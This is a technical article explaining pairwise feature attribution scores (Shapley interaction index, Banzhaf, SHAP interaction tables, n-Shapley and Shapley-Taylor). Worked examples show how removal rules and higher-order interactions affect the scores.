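# Attributing predictions to pairs of features: Shapley interaction scores, Taylor-based scores and their limits compared with logical formulas

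## Single-feature scores, removed features and the two-feature case

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a word in a text or a column in a table, a number for its share of the output. This works well when the features act separately, but in a film review, the words in "not bad" act together. "Bad" alone is negative and "not" alone carries little sentiment, so a positive score for the phrase has to come from the combination.

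Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, discuss a review of this kind that a classifier rates as positive. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, gives high negative scores to both "not" and "bad", although deleting either word would turn the prediction negative. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat negation as a test of both the explanation and the model. They say a network needs fixing if it has no detectable interaction between "not" and the word it modifies.

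Pair scores address this gap by adding a number for each pair of features to the numbers for single features. Most pair scores come from cooperative game theory or from derivatives of the model, and the two families share a few definitions.

### The set function and the Shapley value

Let f be a model with d features and x an input whose prediction needs explaining. For every subset S of the features, the set function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are kept and the others are removed. Most models cannot run with features missing, so removal needs a rule. The simplest rule is to replace the missing values with those of a reference input, called the baseline. In a loan model, the baseline could be an applicant with average income and average debt. In a text model, it is often a blank or unknown word. Subtracting the baseline output from every value of v gives v(∅)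 = 0, and v of the full set is then the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game, turns v into one score per feature. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much v changes when feature i arrives. The average of this change over all orders is the Shapley value φ(i). As a formula:

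φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight in front is the probability that a uniformly random order of the d features places exactly the members of S before i. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this by counting the orders. Of the d! possible orders, exactly |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! place the members of S before i and all other features after it. With three features, the empty set and the set of both other features each get weight 1/3, and the two sets with one other feature each get 1/6.

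Shapley proved that no other scheme has all four of these properties. The scores sum to v of the full set minus v(∅), a property called efficiency. Features that play the same role in v get the same score. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero. The scores for a sum of two set functions are the sums of the scores for each function.

Shapley values can have these properties and still mislead, as in this invented example for the phrase "not bad". Let v(not) = −0.2, v(bad) = −0.6 and v(not, bad) = +0.4. If "not" is added first, it contributes −0.2. If it is added second, it raises the output from −0.6 to 0.4 and contributes 1.0. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. For "bad", the two contributions are −0.6 and +0.6, which average to zero. The scores sum to 0.4, as efficiency requires, but a reader would conclude that "not" is positive and "bad" is irrelevant.

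### The pair difference and the Möbius coefficient

The natural way to measure a joint effect is to add both features at once and subtract what each would have added alone. For features i and j in a context S, meaning a set of other features already present, this gives the pair difference:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The pair difference is the discrete counterpart of a second derivative. As *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains, it is positive when the presence of i increases the contribution of j, and negative when the presence of i decreases it. It is zero if the two features do not interact in that context. For "not bad" the difference is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2, by far the largest number in the example.

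The Möbius coefficient m(S), which game theorists know as the Harsanyi dividend, extends the idea to sets of any size. It is the part of v that appears only when all features in S are present:

m(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For a single feature with v(∅) = 0 this is just v(i). For a pair it is the pair difference in the empty context. For three features the coefficient is v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅), which is what remains of the joint output after subtracting every single and pairwise part. The reverse formula is simpler, and later sections rely on it repeatedly:

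v(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of m(T)

The 2^d coefficients therefore contain the same information as the 2^d values of v. A model with fifty features has 2^50 coefficients, which is too many to read, and any method that reports fewer numbers needs a rule for how the remaining coefficients count toward the scores it reports.

The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the features involved. Suppose a set function equals 1 when all members of T are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T don't affect this function, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable and efficiency forces their scores to sum to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every v is a weighted sum of such functions, with the Möbius coefficients m(T) as weights, so φ(i) is the sum of m(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i. For example, each feature in a pair gets half of the pair's effect, and each feature in a triple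 gets a third of the triple's effect.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use a small game with values v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 4, v(12) = 3, v(13) = 5, v(23) = 7 and v(123) = 8. Only features 2 and 3 produce more together than apart, with m(23) = 7 − 2 − 4 = 1. The coefficients of the other pairs and of the triple are zero. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. They split the extra unit equally between features 2 and 3, so a reader cannot tell from the scores alone that it was a joint effect.

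Gevaert and Saeys also state that the pair difference in context S is the sum of m(L ∪ {i, j}) over all subsets L of S, so it depends on the context. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses the polynomial model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. At the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the model's pair difference for features 1 and 2 is 1 without feature 3 and 2 with it. A single pair score must therefore use one context or average over several, as the Shapley interaction index does with Shapley-type weights.

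### AND, OR and XOR on two features

With two features, the only context is the empty one, so there is one pair difference, m(12). Suppose both features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and the model computes a logical rule. AND returns 1 if both features are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and XOR returns 1 if exactly one is. The table also includes a model that adds half a point for each feature that is 1.

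| Model | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Shapley values | m(12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | −2 |

The AND, OR and additive models all have Shapley values (1/2, 1/2), but the pair score distinguishes them. It is positive for AND, where each feature contributes nothing without the other; negative for OR, where each feature can substitute for the other; and zero for the additive model, where neither feature affects the other's contribution.

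A rejected loan application is a realistic case of OR. Patel and colleagues consider an applicant with low income and high debt for whom correcting either problem alone would not change the decision. Deleting one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. The Shapley values are better because they credit both, but they do not show that fixing only one problem is useless. The applicant can infer this from m(12) = −1 together with v(1) = v(2) = 1.

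The XOR row shows a more serious problem with single-feature scores. Each feature has an effect of +1 alone and loses that amount through its half of the pair effect, −2/2, so it scores zero even though the model uses it. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, state more generally that one cannot tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or of complex interactions, and that a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign.

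The coefficient m(12) also does not identify a rule without the single-feature terms. The rule "feature 1 and not feature 2" has v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 0, which gives m(12) = −1, the same as OR, but its Shapley values, 1/2 and −1/2, differ from those of OR. For rules on two features, m(1), m(2) and m(12) together determine v. For rules on three or more, scores for single features and pairs may not.

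Real models show the same effects with less tidy numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which scored about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the empty baseline. On its own, "but" had a negative effect, yet its Shapley value was positive because its pair scores with "bad" and "enjoyable" were strongly positive. In tabular data, location is the standard example. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a guide to the shapiq software package for such scores, gives a house-price example in which the Shapley values of longitude and latitude are both positive for a house in San Francisco. Separating out the pair effect leaves longitude with a large contribution of its own and latitude with almost none.

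### Three ways to remove a feature

So far a fixed baseline has replaced missing features. This takes little compute, since each v(S) needs only one run of the model, but the scores depend on the baseline. The product x1x2 at the input (1, 1) is an AND when the baseline is (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey change the baseline to (1, 0) and point out that this changes the comparison, because only the second feature now differs from the baseline. The Shapley values become (0, 1) and the pair difference drops from 1 to 0, although the model is the same. In general, the pair difference of this model is (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2) for a baseline (b1, b2), so a baseline of (2, 0) makes it negative.

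Two alternatives average over data instead of relying on one reference point. Interventional removal keeps the features in S at their values in x and draws the others from the data, ignoring any dependence between the two groups. Other names for it are marginal or off-manifold removal. Conditional removal, also known as observational or on-manifold, draws the missing features only from cases that agree with x on the kept ones. In symbols:

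- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)
- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Interventional and conditional removal give the same result if the features are statistically independent. With dependent features, the choice of removal method can produce a nonzero interaction score even when the model contains no interaction.

Let f = x1 + x2, and let the data consist of two equally likely cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the two features are always equal. The input to explain is (1, 1). With neither feature kept, the average output is 0. When only x1 = 1 is kept, interventional removal draws x2 from its own distribution, which has mean 0, so v(1) = 1. Conditional removal draws x2 only from cases with x1 = 1, where x2 is always 1, so v(1) = 2.

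| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| v(1) | 1 | 2 |
| v(2) | 1 | 2 |
| v(12) | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Pair difference | 0 | −2 |

The Shapley values agree, so single-feature scores alone would not reveal the difference, but the pair difference goes from 0 to −2. The conditional column is also exactly twice the OR row of the earlier table, so these numbers alone cannot show whether the model contains an OR or adds two features that happen to be copies.

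The effect does not require perfect copies. Bordt and von Luxburg work out the same additive model for two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Conditional removal yields a pair term of −ρ(x1 + x2), which is −1 at the input (1, 1) when the correlation is 0.5. Interventional removal yields no pair term at any correlation. This holds for any additive model, because each feature has its own term, which under interventional removal takes either its actual value or its average, regardless of which other features are present. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) derives this result for models that add up two groups of features, and shows that the same result under conditional removal requires independent features.

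A one-way dependence between the features is also enough. *RelShap* (2026) presents a linear model αX1 + βX2 in which X2 follows from X1 by a known relation. Keeping X1 also fixes X2, but keeping X2 leaves X1 at its average. If X2 has value b and mean 2.5, this moves β(b − 2.5)/2 of credit from the derived feature, X2, to the root feature, X1. It also gives the pair a difference of −β(b − 2.5), even though the model is purely linear.

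Conditional removal can also miss a real interaction. Suppose the model computes the product x1x2 instead of the sum, on the same copied data. The product is 1 in every case that occurs, so under conditional removal v never changes and every score is zero. Under interventional removal, the average is 1 with neither feature kept, 0 with only one kept, and 1 with both kept, which gives a pair difference of 2. If the features were independent, the difference would be 1. Interventional removal therefore detects the interaction, but its size still depends on how the features vary together, because both are drawn jointly when neither is kept.

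Two features interact in a model f when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, whereas correlation between them is a property of the data. Conditional pair scores combine the two, so a negative score may only mean that the features carry the same information. *InstaSHAP* (2025) accounts for this by distinguishing synergistic from redundant interactions when inputs are correlated. These terms are sensible for conditional scores, as long as readers do not mistake redundancy for something the model computes.

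### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed about which removal rule is right since Shapley values became popular in machine learning. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) observes that the uniqueness theorem does not settle the question, because it applies only after someone has chosen v. The scores in SHAP, the best-known software for computing them, were initially justified by conditional removal but approximated with interventional removal, which is easier to compute.

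Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that the approximation is the correct definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however income and age are related in the world, so finding out what one input does requires setting it and leaving the others as they were. Their example is the model f = x1 with a second binary feature, x2, that always equals x1. The model doesn't use x2, yet conditional removal gives it a Shapley value of x1/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when x1 = 1, while interventional removal gives it zero.

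Others had started from the opposite concern. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) set out to approximate the conditional version more accurately, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the fullest defence of it in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Interventional removal combines values from different cases, which can produce inputs that never occur, such as digits with stray pixels or patients with impossible combinations of measurements. A trained model's predictions on such inputs can be arbitrary. The copied data from above show how serious this is for pair scores. Suppose we add to f = x1 + x2 a term that equals c whenever x1 and x2 differ. The prediction stays the same for every case in the data, but the interventional pair difference is now −c, and c can be any number. The model does contain this interaction, but only for inputs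 on which nobody will ever use it.

Frye and colleagues also show how this freedom can conceal a feature's influence. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data and had similar conditional scores, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero in the suppressed version. In another test, they built outliers by breaking the correlation of five features with fifteen others. Interventional Shapley values failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, far more often than conditional ones. This test favors conditional removal because the broken correlations define the correct answer.

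The dispute takes its name from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who argue that the choice depends on the application. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is largely expected, because the interventional score for a linear model is exactly the change in its output when a feature is set to its average. The interventional ranking does, however, match what a rejected applicant wants to know.

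Their other example, in which the model is only a means of learning about biology, favors conditional scores. They simulated a drug response that depended on the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over correlated genes that the model had dropped. This doesn't settle the case for conditional removal, because Chen and colleagues also found that interventional scores identify the causal genes better when the model is trained with a different penalty that lets it spread weight over correlated genes itself.

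Conditional removal is also difficult in practice because it requires the distribution of the missing features given any set of kept ones, and data rarely determine all of these distributions well. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), current packages estimate conditional scores in many ways but provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional Shapley importance over a whole dataset. The paper proposes such intervals for single features.

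Baseline or interventional removal is better for finding which logical rule a model applies to a pair of features, because that question concerns f and not the data. However, part of the answer may depend on inputs the model will never receive. Conditional removal is preferable for learning what a pair of measurements indicates about the outcome, but a score of −1 under this method should not be taken as evidence of an OR.

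## The Shapley interaction index and SHAP interaction values

In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen defined the standard way to average the pair difference over contexts, for two players in a cooperative game. According to *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it in 1993. Murofushi and Soneda were studying decisions that depend on several criteria, where an analyst wants to know whether two criteria complement or duplicate each other. Practitioners had often assumed that their criteria were independent because they had no suitable tool for modelling interaction, as Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens explain in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. In 1997, Grabisch extended the average to sets of any size. His version is called the Shapley interaction index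 (SII) because it equals the Shapley value for a single feature.

For a pair of features in a model with d features, the index is:

I(i, j) = Σ over all S without i and j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The weights sum to 1, and each context size from 0 to d − 2 has a total weight of 1/(d − 1), divided equally among the contexts of that size. With four features, for example, the empty context and the context of both other features each get 1/3, and the two contexts with one other feature each get 1/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a random procedure that produces the same weights. It treats i and j as one feature, puts the resulting d − 1 features in a random order, and computes the pair difference in the context of the features that come before the pair. The index is the average of this difference over all orders.

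The earlier example used the model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Each feature alone gives v = 1. The pairs give v(12) = 3, v(13) = 2 and v(23) = 2, and all three features together give 5. With three features, every pair has two contexts, each with weight 1/2.

| Pair | Difference without the third feature | Difference with the third feature | I(i, j) |
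|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 |

The model has no x1x3 term, but features 1 and 3 still score 0.5 because both take part in the three-way product.

### The axioms behind the index

The pair difference can be averaged in other ways. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, give a set of axioms that only this average satisfies. Three of them extend Shapley value axioms to pairs: linearity (scores add up when set functions do), symmetry (the names of the features don't matter) and the dummy axiom (a feature that contributes the same amount in every context has a score of zero with any partner). The recursive axiom links pairs to single features by requiring the score of i and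 j to equal the score of i when j is always present, minus the score of i when j is always absent.

Linearity allows any weighted sum of the 2^d values of v. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only weighted sums of pair differences, and adding symmetry makes the weight of a context depend only on its size. Many candidates still satisfy all three axioms, including the Möbius coefficient m(ij), which puts all the weight on the empty context.

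Once the single-feature scores are fixed, the recursive axiom leaves only one possible index. Efficiency for single features fixes these scores as Shapley values. When j is always present, the Shapley value of i is an average of v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over sets S of the other features. When j is always absent, it is an average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over the same sets. Both averages use the Shapley weights for d − 1 features, which are also the weights in the formula for I(i, j), so subtracting the second average from the first gives the index.

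Researchers disagree about how natural the recursive axiom is. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) presents it as a natural extension of how pair differences are built from single contributions. Tsai and colleagues object that its main purpose is to guarantee a unique answer, which may sacrifice other properties. The choice of axiom affects the scores. The chaining interaction index, a rival, also equals the Shapley value for single features and satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry, but it gives each pair in a pure three-way effect 2/3 of that effect, while the Shapley interaction index gives 1/2.

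Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and offer a replacement that is easier to defend. Suppose two features do nothing unless both are present, like the two halves of a password. Their pair difference in any context is then what the two contribute as a block. The replacement axiom requires their pair score to equal the score that the block would receive as a single feature. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two axioms are equivalent, given linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom extended to such blocks. This weakens the objection that the index rests on a technical convenience.

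### The Möbius form and the diagonal integral

In terms of Möbius coefficients, the index has a much shorter formula:

I(i, j) = Σ over all T containing i and j of m(T) / (|T| − 1)

The denominator comes from the random order in which i and j are glued together. The effect m(T) contributes to the pair difference only if all other members of T are already present when the pair arrives. Counting the pair as one member, T has |T| − 1 members, and the pair comes last among them with probability 1/(|T| − 1). In the example, m(12) = 1 and m(123) = 1, so I(1, 2) = 1/1 + 1/2 = 1.5, as before.

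Owen's own tool was a function that turns the choice between keeping and removing a feature into a matter of degree. Keep each feature i independently with probability z_i, and let g(z) be the expected value of v. This function is the multilinear extension of v, and it equals the sum of all m(T), each multiplied by the probabilities of the features in T. For the example,

g = z1 + z2 + z3 + z1z2 + z1z2z3

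The mixed derivative with respect to z1 and z2 is 1 + z3. If all probabilities are set to the same number t, it becomes 1 + t, and its integral from t = 0 to t = 1 is 1.5. In general:

I(i, j) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂²g/∂z_i∂z_j, evaluated at (t, …, t), dt

The points (t, …, t) form the main diagonal of the cube of probabilities. As t increases, the contexts go from having nearly every feature missing to having nearly every feature present, and the index gives all values of t equal weight. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) put this identity to practical use in *TN-SHAP-G*. They fit a compact approximation of g for models that make predictions about molecules, then calculate the scores from a few points on the diagonal.

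### Equal weights: the Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index, which Roubens introduced, averages the same pair differences but gives every context the same weight, 1/2^(d − 2). This is equivalent to evaluating the mixed derivative only at t = 1/2, the centre of the cube. Each effect m(T) then adds m(T)/2^(|T| − 2) to the score of every pair in T.

With three features the two indices are equal, because both give each of the two contexts weight 1/2. They diverge quickly as features are added. In an AND of ten features, every pair has a Shapley interaction index of 1/9 and a Banzhaf interaction index of 1/256. When there are many features, most contexts contain about half of them, so these contexts get most of the weight in the Banzhaf index. In a model with fifty features, the empty context has weight 1/49 in the Shapley interaction index but only 1/2^48 in the Banzhaf index.

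The axioms for the Banzhaf index differ from Shapley's only in replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency, which requires that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. In an AND of three features, for example, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Merging two of them leaves an AND of two features, each with a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which is the required sum. Shapley values violate 2-efficiency here, because each feature has a value of 1/3 before the merger but the merged feature has 1/2 instead of 2/3.

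Patel and colleagues argue that this property matters for explanations of text models. One program may treat "isn't" as a single unit, while another splits it into "is" and "n't". The Banzhaf scores of the two parts add up to the score of the single unit, and a generalized version of the property extends this to pair scores. This is one of their reasons for recommending the Banzhaf interaction index. (One of their examples gives the pair score for the model c·x1x2x3 as c, but their formula gives c/2.) However, even the single-feature scores no longer sum to the prediction. In the AND of three features, they sum to 3/4.

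### SHAP interaction values

The Shapley interaction index reached a wide audience in machine learning through the SHAP software. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, arranged the scores for one prediction in a square table with a row and a column for each feature. They split each pair score equally between two cells:

Φ(i, j) = Φ(j, i) = I(i, j) / 2

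The diagonal cell for a feature holds what remains of its Shapley value:

Φ(i, i) = φ(i) − Σ over all j ≠ i of Φ(i, j)

Each row therefore sums to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table sums to the prediction minus the output with every feature removed. Lundberg and colleagues call the diagonal entries main effects.

The 2018 paper includes a small disease model that is useful for learning to read such a table. The predicted risk is 80 for a person with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. Knowing about only one of the two symptoms raises the expected risk to 40. For a person with both, the pair difference is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20 and each Shapley value is 30, which gives this table:

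| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 |

The four cells sum to 60, the difference between this person's risk and the average. The joint effect of fever and cough is 20, the sum of both off-diagonal cells, so reading only one cell underestimates it by half. The split between individual and joint effects depends on how features are removed. Because the model is an AND, the whole effect would belong to the pair if the baseline were "no fever, no cough". Here two thirds of it lies on the diagonal, because a removed symptom counts as possibly present.

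For real tree models, the software estimates v(S) by following both branches wherever a split uses a missing feature and weighting them by the share of training cases in each. This approximates conditional removal. The later paper also offers an option that treats the features as independent.

Lundberg and colleagues applied the method to a model of the risk of death, trained on 9,932 people in a US health survey with up to twenty years of follow-up. Two people with the same systolic blood pressure could have quite different Shapley values for it. After the pair scores were separated out, the diagonal entries for blood pressure hardly varied among people with the same reading. Most of the variation was now in the scores for the pair of blood pressure and age, because the model predicts a larger increase in risk from high blood pressure in younger people. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg,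 Erion and colleagues, 2019) examined age and sex in a larger version of the study, with 14,407 people. Being male always raised the predicted risk, and the single-feature scores showed little beyond that. The pair scores showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women changes with age and is widest at 60.

A recent study of high blood pressure illustrates how large such scores are compared with single-feature scores. In *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio*, Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026) used data on 5,516 participants in the Chilean National Health Survey. Their tree model predicts the log-odds of hypertension. The table lists average absolute scores. The pair scores come from a random sample of 400 people who were not in the training data.

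| Score | Average absolute size (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.191 |
| Sex | 0.163 |
| Age and sex together | 0.0244 |
| Age and waist together | 0.0140 |

A score of 1.191 multiplies the odds of hypertension by about 3.3, while a score of 0.0244 changes them by about 2.5%, or 5% if the figure covers only one cell and must be doubled. The model therefore adds up mostly separate effects. A cruder comparison in the same study supports this. A logistic regression, which adds up the effects of its inputs on the log-odds scale, ranked a random person with hypertension above a random person without it 88.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the tree model.

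A pair of features can have a small average interaction score but a large effect in a few people. *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights* reports pair scores from a breast cancer survival model that cluster around zero, with the actual interaction effects in the tails of the distributions. A table of scores for one patient can therefore include a large score for a pair whose average is small.

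A negative sign is ambiguous here, as it was for OR and "feature 1 and not feature 2", which both had a pair difference of −1. A negative score for age and blood pressure could mean that either one alone would raise the risk about as much as both, or that old age cancels the effect of blood pressure. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) makes this criticism of Shapley-based indices in general.

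### Why the pair scores add up to too much

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency when it scores pairs as well as single features. The Shapley values already sum to the prediction minus the baseline output, so, as Tsai and colleagues point out, adding the pair scores preserves that total only if they sum to zero. The SHAP table preserves the total by subtracting each feature's pair entries from its Shapley value on the diagonal. The resulting entries are sensible if no interaction involves more than two features, but can be very misleading with larger interactions.

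Dhamdhere and colleagues demonstrate this with the model x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, again at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Each feature contributes 1 by itself, and all three together contribute an extra c. The pair difference for any two features is 0 without the third feature and c with it, so the index is c/2. The indices for the three pairs add up to 3c/2, although the joint effect is c.

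The excess has to come out of the diagonal. Each Shapley value is 1 + c/3, and each feature has two off-diagonal cells of c/4, so its diagonal entry is

1 + c/3 − c/4 − c/4 = 1 − c/6

This is negative when c is greater than 6. (The published text prints 1 − c/3, which would be negative when c is greater than 3, but this does not follow from the formula it gives.) With c = 12, the prediction is 15 and each Shapley value is 5. The pair scores sum to 18, and each diagonal entry is −1. A reader who takes the diagonal entry as the effect of a feature by itself would conclude that each feature lowers the output, when in fact each raises it by 1 alone and never lowers it.

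The excess grows with the number of interacting features. In an AND of d features, every pair has an index of 1/(d − 1). There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so their scores sum to d/2, although the total effect is 1. Each diagonal entry is 1/d − 1/2, which is −0.4 for ten features. The pair scores count an effect among three features one and a half times and an effect among ten features five times, so no single factor can correct the sums in a model that contains interactions of several sizes.

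The exact conversion formulas of Grabisch and colleagues show where the diagonal goes wrong. The indices for sets of all sizes together determine v completely, so it is possible to recover the true effect of a feature alone. With three features, the formula for feature 1 is:

m(1) = φ(1) − [ I(1, 2) + I(1, 3) ] / 2 + I(1, 2, 3) / 6

The SHAP diagonal consists of the Shapley value and the pair terms, without the last term. In the example, the index of the triple is c, so the missing term is c/6, which is the amount by which the diagonal falls short of 1. Halving the pair scores is therefore the correct adjustment for pairs, but it leaves out the corrections for larger sets.

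Defenders of the index can reply that it was never meant to divide a total. Grabisch and colleagues interpret it as the expected pair difference when the context is random, and *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) describes it as an indicator of synergy. On this reading, c/2 is the right value for each pair in the example, because adding feature 2 raises the contribution of feature 1 by c if feature 3 is present and by nothing if it is absent. The sum of 3c/2 is then not a problem, since the pair values do not have to add up to a total.

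The Möbius form implies that all the pair scores of one feature sum to its contribution when it is added last minus its contribution when it is added first. In the example, feature 1 contributes 1 when added first and 1 + c when added last, and its two pair scores sum to c. This sum is a useful summary of how much a feature depends on the others, but efficient alternatives such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap do not generally preserve the equality.

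Fujimoto and colleagues also warn against reading a zero index as an absence of interaction. The index is an average of synergies, and positive and negative synergies may cancel, as they do for every pair in a majority vote of three.

The defence works for the index but is less convincing for the SHAP table. Because the table's cells sum to the prediction, readers may treat each cell as a share of it, and the name "main effect" suggests that the diagonal holds what a feature does alone. One can check this simply by comparing each diagonal entry with v(i) − v(∅), which takes one extra evaluation of v per feature. Any difference proves that the feature takes part in interactions among three or more features, and that the table has spread these over the pairs and the diagonal.

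## Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and other scores that add up to the prediction

An explanation of order 2 has a score for each feature and each pair, but none for larger sets. If these scores must sum to the prediction minus the baseline output, they must also include the effects of larger sets. The SHAP table puts part of these effects on the diagonal, where they can make a helpful feature look harmful. Other placements are possible, and the Shapley axioms do not determine which is right.

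An AND of four features shows how much freedom the axioms leave. The output is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise, so m(1234) = 1 and every other Möbius coefficient is zero. The features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires the same score a for all four single features and the same score b for all six pairs. Efficiency then requires

4a + 6b = 1

The dummy axiom and linearity add no further condition here, so a can be any number. Choosing b = 0 gives the ordinary Shapley values of 1/4. Tsai and colleagues stress that the four axioms determine unique scores when only single features are scored, but not when pairs are scored too. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) therefore characterizes each index by how it distributes pure joint effects such as m(1234).

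### From the SHAP table to n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg extend the SHAP table to a series of explanations of increasing order, which they call n-Shapley values. At order 1 these are ordinary Shapley values. Going from order n − 1 to order n takes two steps. Every set of n features receives its Shapley interaction index as a new score. Every smaller set S then changes by

B(n − |S|) × (sum of the interaction indices of all sets of n features that contain S)

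Here B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6 and B(3) = 0 are the first Bernoulli numbers, a sequence from number theory. Using them as factors keeps the total constant. At order 2, the factor −1/2 gives exactly the diagonal of the SHAP table. The table below shows the procedure applied to the AND of four features.

| Order | Each single | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | |
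| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | | |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to 1 when each score is multiplied by the number of sets of that size (four singles, six pairs and four triples). At order 4 the scores are the Möbius coefficients, as they are in any model when the order equals the number of features. The singles at order 2 and the pairs at order 3 have negative scores, although adding a feature never lowers the output of an AND. At order 2 the pair scores sum to 2, so the single scores must sum to −1.

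### Shapley-Taylor: larger effects go to the top order

Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this cancellation by settling the lower scores first. In a Shapley-Taylor explanation of order 2, a single feature gets its effect alone, v(i) − v(∅). For a pair, put all features in a random order, take those that come before both i and j, and compute the pair difference in that context. The pair's score is the average over all orders. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the closed form is:

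ST(i, j) = (2/d) × Σ over all S without i and j of [ 1 / C(d − 1, |S|) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The Shapley interaction index (SII) joins i and j into a single unit before shuffling the features. If i and j are shuffled separately, the context contains only the features before whichever of the two comes first, so small contexts get more weight. With four features, the empty context then has weight 1/2, the two one-feature contexts have a total weight of 1/3, and the context containing both other features has weight 1/6. SII gives each context size a total weight of 1/3.

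A joint effect m(T) contributes to the pair difference only if i and j are the last two members of T to arrive. Every pair in T is equally likely to come last, so each gets the same share:

ST(i, j) = Σ over all T containing i and j of m(T) / C(|T|, 2)

Each pair in a triple thus gets a third of the triple's effect, and each pair in the AND of four gets 1/6.

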